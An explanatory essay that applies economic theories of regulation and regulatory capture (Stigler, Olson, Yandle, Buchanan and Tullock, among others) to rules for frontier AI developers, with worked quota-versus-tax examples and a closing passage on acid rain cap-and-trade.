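# Which AI Regulations Frontier Developers Will Resist or Capture, and Why

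## Frontier developers, the rules proposed for them, and how industries influence regulation

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, legislators in the United States and Europe have debated many rules for these companies and adopted some of them. The rules differ in strictness and in form, which is called the regulatory instrument. A government can tax the computing power used to train a model, require a permit before training, let injured people sue, or make developers publish what they know. The choice of instrument matters politically because two rules that would reduce the same harm by the same amount can have very different effects on a company's profits, so the company may lobby for one and fight the other.

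Economists and political scientists have studied this pattern since the 1960s, mostly in older industries such as oil, railways, trucking and paper. Their theories yield fairly definite predictions about which rules an industry will resist and which it will try to shape, though the most quotable theory is also the most overstated.

### What each company stands to lose

Frontier developers differ in how they fund their work. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investment and on revenue from their models, so a rule that delays a release by six months affects nearly everything they sell. Google and Meta can pay for training out of advertising revenue. All of them, though, can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over a very large business. If a rule cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion and 50% from a start-up with $40 million. Such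 a rule works as an entry barrier (a cost or legal requirement that newcomers must meet before they can compete), whatever its drafters intended.

The developers' suppliers have different interests. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips on which developers train models, cares less about which developer wins than about how much computing they all buy. A tax on computing would therefore threaten it directly, while a duty on developers to publish safety reports would cost it almost nothing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out data centres, so they also want developers to buy more computing, but Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic.

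Open-weight developers publish a model's trained parameters so that others can run it independently. Mistral in France, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Meta, with its Llama models, have all done this. After publication, the developer cannot recall the model or see who uses it. Rules that make developers liable for whatever users later do, or require them to be able to switch a model off, could therefore end open-weight publication. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers could tolerate both rules. Investors are similarly divided. A fund with a large stake in one leading developer gains from rules that keep rivals out, while a venture capital firm with small stakes in a hundred start-ups loses from them.

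(These are inferences from how each company makes its money. Companies sometimes take positions that cut against them, and those cases are the informative ones.)

A rule can raise an industry's costs and still leave most of the industry better off. *The Political Economy of Federal Regulatory Activity* (Leone and Jackson, 1981) illustrates this with a hypothetical industry whose plants face different compliance costs. Plants with 60 per cent of the capacity can comply for $1 or less per unit of output, while for 10 per cent of capacity the cost exceeds $5. If the rule raises the market price by $2, the owners of close to 75 per cent of capacity gain, because their extra revenue exceeds their extra cost. They should support the rule, and the other owners should oppose it. Whether this applies to AI depends on whether a rule would raise prices, which is far from certain because several well-funded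 developers are competing for the same customers.

### External harm and the instruments

The usual case for regulating developers rests on external harm, which is damage to people who are neither buyer nor seller. Suppose an extra month of safety testing would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales but prevent $200 million in expected damage to strangers, say from cyberattacks that the model makes easier. The testing is worth doing overall, but a developer that doesn't have to pay for the damage would lose $50 million by testing and gain nothing.

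A compute levy is a tax or fee on the chips, energy or processing used to train or run models. For example, a government might charge a fixed sum for every hour that a chip runs. A token tax is similar, but it applies to the units of text or data that a model processes or to the revenue from selling them. Under a compute levy, a developer can carry on as long as it pays. The levy is blunt because a careful developer and a careless one with the same chips owe the same amount.

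Licensing requires government approval before a company trains, uses or releases a model. An agency might forbid any training run above a set size until it has accepted the developer's safety plan. A standard prescribes conduct or results. For example, a law might require every developer to protect its model's parameters with specified security controls. Both are forms of direct control, meaning rules that limit or prescribe conduct without charging for it. Firms often prefer direct control to a tax, for reasons the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out in 1975.

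Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens. For example, a hospital that lost its records in an attack planned with a model's help could sue the company that trained the model. Disclosure rules require developers to publish or report information, such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Audit rules require an outside check. An independent evaluator might test a model before release and tell the regulator whether the developer had followed its own safety policy. Under disclosure and audit rules, the developer still decides whether to release the model, unless the law attaches some consequence to what the disclosures or audits reveal.

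### Small groups with large stakes

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people in large groups mostly won't act on a common interest, even when every member would gain if they did.

A member of a group will pay for a whole lobbying campaign if its own share of the group's gain exceeds the campaign's cost, which is much more likely when the members are few and large. If a rule is worth $1 billion to an industry of five equal firms, each stands to gain $200 million, so any one of them would pay for a $20 million campaign alone. If a loss of the same $1 billion is spread over 100 million people, nobody campaigns, because each person loses only $10, no single person's effort will decide the matter, and each would benefit from a successful campaign without joining it.

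Olson used this to explain why business lobbies were so numerous in a country with majority rule. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. A very large firm with its own distinct political interest hardly needs an association, because it is a "group of one". People who cite Olson tend to forget that he thought a single industry is strong on questions that matter mainly to itself, where it is normally the only organised force, but that business as a whole has the same trouble organising as other large groups. The National Association of Manufacturers spent up to $5.5 million a year on politics and still failed to stop measures it opposed.

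Frontier developers are a very small group with large stakes in regulation. On Olson's account, they should have the most influence on matters that only they follow, such as the definition of a covered model or the wording of a testing requirement, and less once unions, churches, parents and other industries have all organised around AI.

### Regulation that an industry wants

Olson explains which groups organise. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), listed four things an organised industry would request from government: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitutes (or in favour of complementary products), and price-fixing.

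Stigler asked why the American oil industry had obtained import quotas instead of a cash subsidy. The quotas cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry. His answer was that refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every new firm it drew into refining, whereas a limit on entry protects the existing firms' rent, which is profit above what is needed to keep a firm in business. He hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Railways sought limits on trucking because it was a substitute for rail. Texas and Louisiana capped payloads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that competed with the railway by serving two or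 more stations, and at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

If Stigler's theory holds for AI, developers will seek licences that are hard for newcomers to get, burdens on open-weight models, and public help with power lines and data centres, and they will oppose taxes. Stigler acknowledged that some regulation is plainly onerous, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he considered such cases exceptional.

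Stigler famously wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. His own evidence was weaker than this claim. In his statistics on when American states began to license 11 occupations, only nine of 22 coefficients were significant, though all nine had the sign he expected, and he called the results "not robust". A reassessment fifty years later in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, lists the sentence as his chief overclaim. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although later writers have associated it with him.

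Stigler was attacking the view that governments regulate to correct market failures. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, objected that if this view were right, regulation would be concentrated where there is monopoly or external harm, and that it is not. AI is a poor case for choosing between this view and Stigler's, because it has a few dominant firms and plausible external harms, so we would expect regulation under either. The existence of AI rules is therefore little evidence of whose purposes they serve.

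### Regulators who also need votes

Stigler's industry gets more or less what it pays for. Sam Peltzman's 1976 article *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* added the voters. His regulator wants political support, *M*, which falls as the price *p* that consumers pay goes up and rises with the industry's profit *π*. Profit itself depends on the price. The regulator raises the price until the support lost among consumers just equals the support gained from the industry:

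−∂*M*/∂*p* = (∂*M*/∂*π*) × (d*π*/d*p*)

At the price a monopolist would choose, d*π*/d*p* is zero, so a slightly higher price adds no profit to offset consumers' anger. The regulator must therefore set the price below the monopoly level, and will set it above the competitive level as long as the industry has enough support to offer. If one side starts to care more, the price moves in its favor. For AI, the laxity of the rules takes the place of price. The same developers with the same lobbying budget should get weaker rules when the public is not focused on AI and stricter ones after a frightening incident.

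Peltzman later softened Stigler's thesis further. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, illustrates his later view with drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010. Such rules may well make people safer on balance, but they also carry high fixed costs that large firms absorb more easily. Many smaller banks left the market after Dodd-Frank. Because one rule can protect both the public and incumbents, it is hard to infer anyone's purposes from the results.

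### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and their benefits fall on a few people or on many. The table shows his four kinds of politics, with examples from a teaching handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
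| Costs fall on many | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Stigler's theory describes the lower left cell, client politics. Technology Liberation Front (2010), a technology policy blog, treats "client politics" as another name for regulatory capture. That goes too far, because a subsidised harbour can benefit only a small group and still be worth building. Most AI safety rules look like entrepreneurial politics, since a handful of developers would bear the costs and nearly everyone might be a little safer. Olson's logic implies that such laws are unlikely to pass. The political scientist Melnick discusses the same inference about pollution laws, where the many citizens who want clean air are disorganised and the costs fall on relatively few companies.

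Such laws still pass. Wilson's explanation was the policy entrepreneur, someone who mobilises a public that would not organise itself, and the American water pollution law of 1972 fits it well. In Leone and Jackson's account, the share of Americans who thought water pollution a serious problem rose from 35 per cent in 1965 to 74 per cent in 1970. Senator Edmund Muskie was preparing to run for president, and when the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's organisation accused him of weakness on the issue, he responded with a strict bill. The Senate passed it 86 to 0, and Congress then enacted the law over a presidential veto. Leone and Jackson expected trouble afterwards because the costs had been vague when the public backed the bill, and support could erode once regulators wrote the detailed rules and the costs had to be paid. A law's passage is therefore poor evidence of its political durability,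 meaning whether it survives changes of government and keeps its force.

A rule's cell also depends on who one thinks bears its costs. A licensing rule belongs in the upper right if it mainly burdens frontier developers. If it mainly keeps out their rivals, customers pay higher prices, so the rule belongs in the lower left and the developers will support it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

As a government economist in the 1970s, Bruce Yandle found that some firms were afraid of losing the costly rules he had expected industry to oppose. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they shut competitors for the day.

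Yandle argues that regulation needs both groups to last. The Baptists supply a public justification and monitor enforcement, while the bootleggers supply money and political help. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he added that the Baptists care about the principle of a law and the bootleggers about its details. His best example is a 1977 amendment to American air pollution law that required costly scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, at every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated the amendment, and so did producers of dirty eastern coal, because it removed the advantage of their cleaner western competitors.

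Yandle's signs of a bootlegger include requiring a particular technology when a standard for results would have done, setting stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, and grandfathering, which means giving existing firms free permits or exempting them from rules that newcomers face. He also thought national firms would prefer uniform federal rules to lawsuits, because no industry can build a cartel around unpredictable judges. He doubted that anyone could name a firm that had lobbied for a tax on itself. In AI, people who fear catastrophe are the natural Baptists, and they could end up allied with a developer whose favoured safety method the rule requires.

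The theory's weakness is that it fits too easily. Yandle remarked that once one knows it, bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere". Almost any rule helps somebody, so a determined observer can almost always find a firm that gained and call it the bootlegger.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, took aim at exactly this habit. They define regulatory capture as the consistent or repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges it should show three things:

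- a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one specific enough that evidence or argument could prove it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither benefit nor motive is enough to prove capture on this test. Their cautionary example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since it would in time come round to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only that an interested party predicted capture, not that he was right. Even in the case they think comes closest to meeting the test, the Civil Aeronautics Board, there is not enough proof that the airlines' own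 action and intent caused the shift.

An imaginary bill that requires independent audits of every frontier developer shows how this would work. If a developer tells legislators that a 30-day deadline is unworkable and they change it to 60, that is ordinary lobbying, unless someone can show that the extra month leaves the public worse off. If another developer spends millions to defeat the bill and fails, that is resistance, because there was action, and perhaps intent, but policy did not change.

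A third developer supports the bill because its leaders believe audits prevent disasters, and it profits when two start-ups cannot afford the auditors. This developer benefits and even has a motive, but to call it capture, a critic would need to show that a different rule (an exemption for small firms, say) would have served the public better, and that the developer knowingly worked to keep that rule out. A fourth developer would meet all three requirements if it got the agency to let companies choose their own auditors and keep the findings secret, and its internal messages showed that it wanted audits that would find nothing.

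The fourth developer has weakened a rule without raising a barrier against anyone. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and they think most of the plausible cases of capture in recent decades are of this kind. One of their examples is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss are more hesitant to call it capture when an elected legislature weakens a rule, because voters can respond at the next election.

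They also distinguish between strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a complete replacement, and weak capture, where industry influence has made a rule worse but the rule still does more good than harm. They suspect weak capture is fairly common. If so, evidence that a developer influenced an AI law is a reason to repair the law, but only sometimes a reason to repeal it.

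The test's designers admit that it will miss some real capture, because proof of intent is hard to get. Such misses may be common in AI. Von Knebel observes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that the expertise needed to regulate frontier models sits almost entirely inside the companies. A developer can steer a regulator by choosing which evidence to share, and that leaves little trace.

The account of the public interest, though, is the requirement most likely to cause disputes. Someone who thinks frontier models could kill millions of people will see a weakened testing rule as a clear shift away from the public interest, while someone who thinks the danger is mostly hype will see the same amendment as removing a pointless cost. They could agree on every fact about the lobbying and still disagree about whether it was capture.

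## Buchanan and Tullock on why firms prefer quotas to taxes

To tell whether an industry has captured a rule, we need to know which rules it would want. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked this out for pollution in a 1975 article, *Polluters' Profits and Political Response: Direct Controls Versus Taxes*. Most economists wanted governments to tax pollution, but governments nearly always limited it directly instead. Buchanan and Tullock explained this by arguing that polluters prefer limits, because a limit on pollution can also limit output, which raises prices.

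### The model

Buchanan and Tullock assume an industry of many identical firms, each too small to influence the price. A firm's average cost falls as it spreads its fixed costs over more units, then rises as it strains its capacity. Competition pushes the price down to the lowest average cost, where a firm earns just enough to stay in business. Buchanan and Tullock also assume that every unit of output brings a fixed amount of pollution, so a firm can pollute less only by producing less.

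Now suppose the government orders every firm to cut its output by the same fraction and bars new firms from the industry. Supply shrinks, the price rises, and unless the cut is very deep, the new price exceeds average cost. The firms earn cartel profits without having to organise a cartel. The economist Michael Maloney points out in the Clemson University lecture notes *The Structure of Costs and the Competitive Equilibrium* that such a quota needs enforcement, because at the higher price every firm wants to produce more.

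A tax can bring output down to the same level by a different route. Each firm pays on every unit it makes, and at first the price rises by less than the tax, so firms lose money. Some close, and supply keeps shrinking until the price covers both cost and tax. The survivors are then back where they started, and the money that a quota would have left with the firms is in the treasury. (Stigler made a related point about oil: a tariff on imports would have kept for the treasury the profits that Stigler saw import quotas hand to the industry.)

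Buchanan and Tullock then assumed that the industry gets the rule it prefers. In *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (1997), Keohane, Revesz and Stavins treat this assumption as typical of economic theories of regulation, which tend to leave out politicians.

### A worked example

Suppose an industry has 100 identical firms, and making *q* units costs each firm 100 + *q*², where the 100 is a fixed cost. Average cost is lowest at 10 units, where it is 20. Buyers will pay *P* = 40 − *Q*/50 per unit when the industry makes *Q* units. If each firm makes 10 units, the industry makes 1,000 and the price is 20. Each firm then takes in 200 and has costs of 200, including a normal return to its investors, so its profit is zero.

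A quota of 8 units per firm cuts output to 800 and raises the price to 40 − 16 = 24. Each firm takes in 8 × 24 = 192 and spends 100 + 64 = 164, for a profit of 28. Maloney's enforcement problem arises here because a ninth unit would cost a firm 17 to make and would sell for about 24.

The firms would prefer a somewhat stricter quota. Profit per firm is 40*q* − 3*q*² − 100, which peaks at about 33 when the quota is 6⅔ units and falls to zero at 3⅓ units, below which the firms lose money. More generally, according to the Clemson University notes, some restriction makes existing firms better off as long as buyers purchase less at higher prices and new firms cannot enter, but too much can make them worse off. An industry that likes quotas may therefore still oppose one that is too strict.

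Closed entry is essential to the industry's gain from a quota. If newcomers could also have a quota of 8 units each, 21 of them would find it worth entering. The price would then be 20.64, each firm's profit would be about 1, and output would be back up to 968. A per-firm limit with open entry therefore does little for the industry or the public.

If the government instead charges a tax of 4 per unit, each firm expands until the cost of one more unit, 2*q*, plus the tax equals the price. With 100 firms, each makes 9 units and the price is 22. Each firm takes in 198, spends 181 on production and 36 on tax, and loses 19. Firms leave until 80 remain. Each remaining firm makes 10 units and sells them for 24 apiece, of which 4 goes to the government, and its profit is zero again.

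Customers end up in the same place under both rules, paying 24 for each of 800 units. The quota, though, leaves 2,800 with the firms, while the tax gives 3,200 to the government. (The missing 400 is the waste from running 100 plants at 8 units when 80 plants at 10 would be cheaper.)

Tradable permits can affect profits like a quota or like a tax, depending on whether firms get them free. If the government gives each firm 8 free permits, one per unit, and all 100 firms stay open, each still makes a profit of 28. If the firms must buy their permits, each permit will cost 8, because the eighth unit costs 16 to make and sells for 24. Each firm then pays 64 for its permits, turning its profit of 28 into a loss of 36. A tax of 8 per unit would have the same effect. If the government returned the tax revenue to the firms in equal shares, each would get 64 and again make a profit of 28. Firms therefore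 object to someone else keeping the revenue, not necessarily to the tax itself.

Free permits also solve the problem of entry. Once firms can close and sell their permits, the permit price settles at 4, with 80 firms making 10 units each. Each of the 100 original holders ends up 32 ahead, including the 20 that have stopped producing. A newcomer can enter, but it must buy ten permits for 40, which leaves it no profit.

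### When the price cannot rise

The results so far depend on the price going up. Suppose instead that rivals not covered by the rule will supply any amount at a price of 20. In AI these might be foreign developers, or anyone who runs an open-weight model that customers consider good enough. Under the quota, each firm sells 8 units at 20, takes in 160, spends 164 and loses 4. Under a tax of 4 per unit, it also makes 8 units, but it pays 32 in tax as well and loses 36.

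| Profit per firm, before any firm leaves | Price can rise | Price stays at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 |
| Quota of 8 units, or 8 free permits | 28 | −4 |
| Tax of 4 per unit | −19 | −36 |
| 8 permits at the market price | −36 | −36 |

The firms now oppose both rules, but they oppose the tax more. If these conditions continued, all of them would eventually close under either rule. They would ask for the rule to cover the outside rivals too, so a developer's attitude to a cap on its own models may depend on how the same law treats open-weight models.

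Coggins, Goodkind and colleagues (2018), in *Price Effects, Inefficient Environmental Policy, and Windfall Profits*, proved for a wide class of cost and demand curves that a direct limit can create windfall profits for a competitive industry, while an equivalent tax can't under quite general conditions. They also proved that neither rule creates these profits if input and output prices are fixed.

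They also found a source of windfalls that Buchanan and Tullock's argument doesn't need. If the regulated firms buy most of some input, a limit on their output reduces demand for the input and makes it cheaper. Frontier developers and the data centres that serve them buy a large share of the most advanced chips. A cap on computing could therefore push part of its cost on to Nvidia, even if developers couldn't charge their customers a cent more. (Coggins and colleagues assume a competitive market for the input, which the market for such chips is not, so the size of this effect is anyone's guess.)

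### What the critics left standing

In a comment also titled *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, Yohe objected that Buchanan and Tullock had compared a tax with a quota that wasn't equivalent to it, and that the regulated firms kept the difference. He argued that with an equivalent quota, firms would no longer generally prefer quotas and economists would no longer generally prefer taxes.

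The example supports his point. A government that sold 800 permits to the highest bidders would end up with 80 firms, a permit price of 4 and no profit for anyone, as with the tax of 4. So the claim that "firms prefer quotas to taxes" is too broad. According to Stavins (2004), in *Introduction to the Political Economy of Environmental Regulations*, the economist Robert Hahn also concluded that Buchanan and Tullock showed why industry prefers one type of standard to one type of tax. This matters less for explaining what firms lobby for, because they lobby over the rules that legislators offer them, and those have mostly been limits that firms did not have to pay for.

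Buchanan and Tullock also tried to explain why ordinary people might choose quotas for themselves. Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, found a plain mistake in this explanation. An example with two neighbours, Ann and Bob, shows the problem. Smoke from each one's wood fire bothers the other, and each burns 10 loads at a price of 10. A tax of 2 per load leads Ann to cut back to 6 loads and Bob to 8, and the government splits the 28 it collects equally between them. After the refund, and leaving aside the benefit of cleaner air, Ann is worse off by 2 and Bob by 4. Equal quotas of 7 loads each would produce the same total smoke but leave Ann worse off by 2.25 and Bob by 4.50. Both neighbours therefore prefer the tax, whereas Buchanan and Tullock thought they might disagree.

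Main and Baird's criticism doesn't affect the argument about industries, but it does show how much the refund matters. They thought the real reason people accept equal quotas is that they value government spending at less than the tax they pay. A developer that doubts it will get back any of the proceeds of a compute levy has the same reason to accept a quota.

The narrower claim that existing firms will prefer a limit that carries no charge to a tax or to permits they must buy still holds. They will even prefer such a limit to no rule at all if the price of their product can rise and new firms stay out. Donald Dewees extended this analysis to workers in 1983. According to Stavins, he found that both employees and shareholders generally suffer more from pollution charges or tradable permits than from a uniform standard, especially when the standard is stricter for new plants. The result depends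 on how the government allocates the permits and how easily workers and capital can move elsewhere.

### Evidence from cotton dust

Real firms can also cut pollution by installing equipment or changing their inputs. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, allowed for this and asked when a limit would still raise profits. Keohane and colleagues list the paper's three sufficient conditions: the restricted output is one that some unrestricted firm would have produced at lowest cost, pollution increases with output, and the rule raises average cost more at high output than at low.

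Maloney and McCormick then looked at share prices. If investors expect a rule to raise an industry's profits, its shares should rise on the news. Their main case was a limit on cotton dust, which damages textile mill workers' lungs. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration had issued the limit, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1981. Maloney and McCormick found unusually high returns for the textile firms, as their theory predicted, and further support in a court-ordered change to air pollution rules.

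The cotton result did not hold up well. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, found that none of the main events in the standard's history had a statistically significant effect on share prices. Taken together, the events suggested that investors expected the standard either to harm cotton firms or to have no effect. Their best estimate was that the firms lost about 23 per cent of their market value, and they found no advantage for larger firms. The two studies seem to disagree partly because they used different data. According to Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, Maloney and McCormick had monthly returns for 14 firms around a single event, while Hughes and colleagues had daily returns and 17 events, which is the better test.

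Feroz and colleagues compared the textile firms' revenues with the assets, equity and costs behind them from 1974 to 1991. The surviving firms became more efficient after the standard took effect, and large firms did better than small ones. This gives Maloney and McCormick only weak support, because the number of firms was falling throughout and only those that had coped were left to measure. Textile makers also faced growing competition from imports, which would have held prices down. The cotton dust standard may belong in the right-hand column of the table.

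### Raising rivals' costs

In Buchanan and Tullock's model, all the firms in an industry gain or lose together. When firms differ, one may favor a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. The economists Salop and Scheffman developed this idea for antitrust law in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), as an alternative to predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up.

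Predatory pricing is often a bad strategy. The predator usually sells more than its victim, so it loses more money, and it recovers that money only if the victim leaves the market and stays out. Raising a rival's costs avoids these problems. In *Cost-Raising Strategies*, Salop and Scheffman (1987) showed that this strategy is credible, can be profitable even if the rival never leaves, and doesn't require market power in the usual sense. Their examples were private, such as buying more of a scarce input than the firm needs. Regulation can also raise rivals' costs, which is how it helped the plants with low compliance costs in Leone and Jackson's hypothetical industry.

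Some firms do seem to have behaved this way. Keohane and colleagues mention that DuPont and Imperial Chemical Industries, the largest makers of ozone-depleting chemicals, supported a ban on them, largely because they were best able to develop substitutes. Cato Institute's *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation* reports that environmental rules reduced the number of plants and raised their average size in industries with major clean-up problems. This doesn't show that the owners of the remaining plants had asked for the rules.

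Leone and Jackson also found evidence on the other side in congressional votes on water pollution. Members with a paper producer in their district voted against control, whether that producer stood to gain or lose against its competitors. One explanation is that nobody knew how the agency would write the detailed rules, so even the likely winners couldn't count on winning. For the same reason, a frontier developer may oppose a vague AI bill that would have helped it.

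### Four puzzles about pollution rules

Keohane and colleagues described four ways in which American pollution policy differed from what economists recommended, and explained them by treating politics as a market. Firms, environmental groups and unions demand particular instruments, and legislators supply them, though this does the legislators some political harm.

Governments used direct standards far more than taxes or tradable permits, even though taxes and permits can achieve the same reduction in pollution more cheaply. Firms' dislike of taxes partly explains this, but it can't explain why standards were also more common than free permits, which are at least as profitable for firms. Most of the explanation for that lies with legislators, who supply the regulation. They and their staff are often lawyers and know how standards work. People notice a tax, but they don't notice the cost of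 a standard because it is part of the price of goods. Legislators can also announce a strict standard and then quietly add exemptions. Environmental groups objected to taxes and permits on moral grounds, calling them "licenses to pollute." They also had tactical objections, since a later Congress might cut a tax and the committees that write tax law were less friendly to them than the environment committees.

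Pollution standards were also much stricter for new plants than for old ones, even though this can increase pollution by encouraging firms to keep old, dirty plants running. The gap exists because existing firms like the barrier to entry, and legislators would much rather burden a factory that hasn't been built yet than one that employs voters.

When the United States did use market instruments for pollution, it nearly always gave tradable permits away to existing polluters. This grandfathering gives existing firms the rent and gives legislators something valuable to distribute among states and companies in return for votes, which an auction would not. Congress heard the same argument about airport landing slots in 1986. Large airlines, which already held most of the slots, supported grandfathering, and smaller airlines that wanted to expand, such as People Express, called for an auction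 or a lottery.

Market instruments became more popular from the late 1980s because pollution control was getting expensive, politics had moved towards markets, and more people understood the idea. The Environmental Defense Fund also saw a chance to distinguish itself from other environmental groups by supporting permit trading for acid rain. Keohane and colleagues expected market instruments to suit new problems best, because nobody yet has a stake in existing rules. By that reasoning, a tax or permit scheme for AI should be easier to pass early than late.

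Keohane and colleagues acknowledged that almost nobody had tested this explanation, although its parts fit together well. Researchers had measured what firms gained from regulation, but hardly ever what firms spent to get one instrument instead of another.

### Where AI departs from the model

Frontier developers are few and unequal. A quota raises the price by forcing competitors to restrict output together, so it raises the price less where a few sellers already keep it high. If one owner ran all 100 plants in the example and kept them open, it would already make 6⅔ units in each, and a quota of 8 would change nothing. A uniform cap on training runs would also restrict only the leaders. The developer in fifth place might welcome it as a chance to catch up, while the leader would want a quota based on past use, which would preserve its lead. Quotas based on past use also give companies that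 expect them a reason to use more now.

A fixed quota becomes much more profitable as demand grows. If demand in the example doubles at every price and the quota stays at 8, the price rises to 32 and the profit per firm from 28 to 92. But a developer that expects to be ten times larger in three years will compare the 92 with what it hoped to earn by growing, and it may well prefer no quota. Writing about pollution, Keohane and colleagues say that firms with no plans to expand gain most from entry barriers, while firms with ambitious plans want weaker barriers or ones that stop only newcomers.

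Buchanan and Tullock's firms also cover their costs out of current sales, whereas some frontier developers spend heavily on chips and training years before they expect the revenue. A compute levy would take money from these developers while they still rely on investors, and a strict cap could leave them with data centres they aren't allowed to use fully. But part of the spending may serve only to keep up with rivals. If so, a cap that reliably bound everyone could save each developer a great deal of money without any rise in prices, and a developer might sincerely want such a cap but still refuse to cut back before its rivals do.

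The most important difference between pollution and AI is probably the kind of harm. A chimney emits smoke every day in amounts that an inspector can measure, so a government can charge for it by the tonne. The worst harms people fear from AI are rare, very large, and only loosely related to how much computing a developer uses. This makes a tax rate hard to set and pushes legislators towards approvals, lawsuits and inspections, none of which Buchanan and Tullock considered. Fullerton (2001), in *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, covers a wider range, including legal liability, and found that governments could design eight kinds of policy to be equally efficient but distribute the gains and losses differently. That result is encouraging for extending Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning to AI, but doing so requires comparing more than quotas and taxes.

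### Five questions to ask of any AI rule

1. Does the firm pay on every unit? A developer that meets a standard pays for compliance and then uses its chips freely, while under a levy it keeps paying for the use that the government is content to allow. Expect resistance to the levy, and less of it if the money comes back to developers as credits or grants.

2. Does the rule keep newcomers out? It can do so openly, with a limited number of licences, or through a fixed cost that only large companies can easily bear. Established developers have more reason to accept such a rule, particularly if they can expand under it themselves.

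3. Can developers pass the cost on to customers? They can if all their serious competitors face the same cost. If customers can switch to a foreign or open-weight model outside the rule, even a free quota is a loss.

4. Who writes the details? Stavins describes a study by James Hamilton of votes in Congress on the 1985 renewal of Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Concentrated interests had more influence on the amendments that chose between taxes, liability and disclosure than on the final vote, which the public was more likely to notice. A developer that can't stop a popular bill may do quite well out of its definitions, or out of the agency that fills them in later.

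5. Could the rule stop a product or impose an unlimited cost? The worst outcome in the example was a loss of 36, and a company can plan for a loss it can calculate. A refused licence could wipe out the return on a model that cost billions to train, and a single judgment after a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns. Even a small chance of either may matter more to a developer than a certain tax, and favourable answers to the other four questions might not be enough to win its support.

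## Cap-and-trade from acid rain to carbon

If existing firms will accept a limit that carries no charge, a government should be able to win them over by capping pollution and giving them the permits. The United States tried this in 1990 with sulphur dioxide from power plants, the main cause of acid rain. Congress gave the plants' owners permits expected to be worth about $5 billion a year, and a measure that had been stuck for a decade passed easily. Governments later used the same design for carbon dioxide, with much more mixed results.

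### How permits can pay for votes

Under cap-and-trade, a government decides how much of a pollutant it will allow in total (the cap), issues permits that add up to that amount, and makes each polluter hand in one permit for every ton it emits. A polluter short of permits can cut its emissions or buy more from polluters that have permits to spare.

Suppose two power plants each emit 10,000 tons a year, and the cap for both together is 10,000. The first plant can cut emissions for $100 a ton by switching to cleaner coal, while the second would need equipment that costs $500 per ton avoided. If the law made each plant halve its emissions, they would spend $3 million in total. If each plant instead gets 5,000 permits and a permit sells for $300, the first plant eliminates all its emissions for $1 million and sells its permits to the second for $1.5 million. The total cleanup cost falls to $1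 million, and both plants are better off than under equal cuts.

Now suppose a senator from the second plant's state secures all 10,000 permits for it. The first plant still eliminates its emissions, because that is cheaper than buying permits. Pollution and the total cost of cleanup stay the same, but the first plant pays $1 million and the second pays nothing. As long as trading is cheap, the initial allocation determines who pays and little else. This makes permits unusually convenient for winning legislators' votes, because under a fixed cap the cost falls on the other permit holders, whereas granting an exemption from a standard weakens the standard.

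### Breaking the deadlock over acid rain

Joskow and Schmalensee, in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, describe who stopped the acid rain bills of the 1980s. John Dingell of Michigan, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, blocked every amendment to the Clean Air Act because any of them would probably have tightened car standards. Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, represented West Virginia, which mined high-sulphur coal. President Reagan opposed environmental regulation generally. The costs would have fallen mainly on a few Midwestern states with old, dirty plants. Some bills proposed a national electricity tax to spread those costs, but the Western and Northeastern states opposed it.

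Earlier grandfathering had helped keep those old plants running. By 1985, units that did not meet the 1971 federal standard for new plants produced 83 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from power plants.

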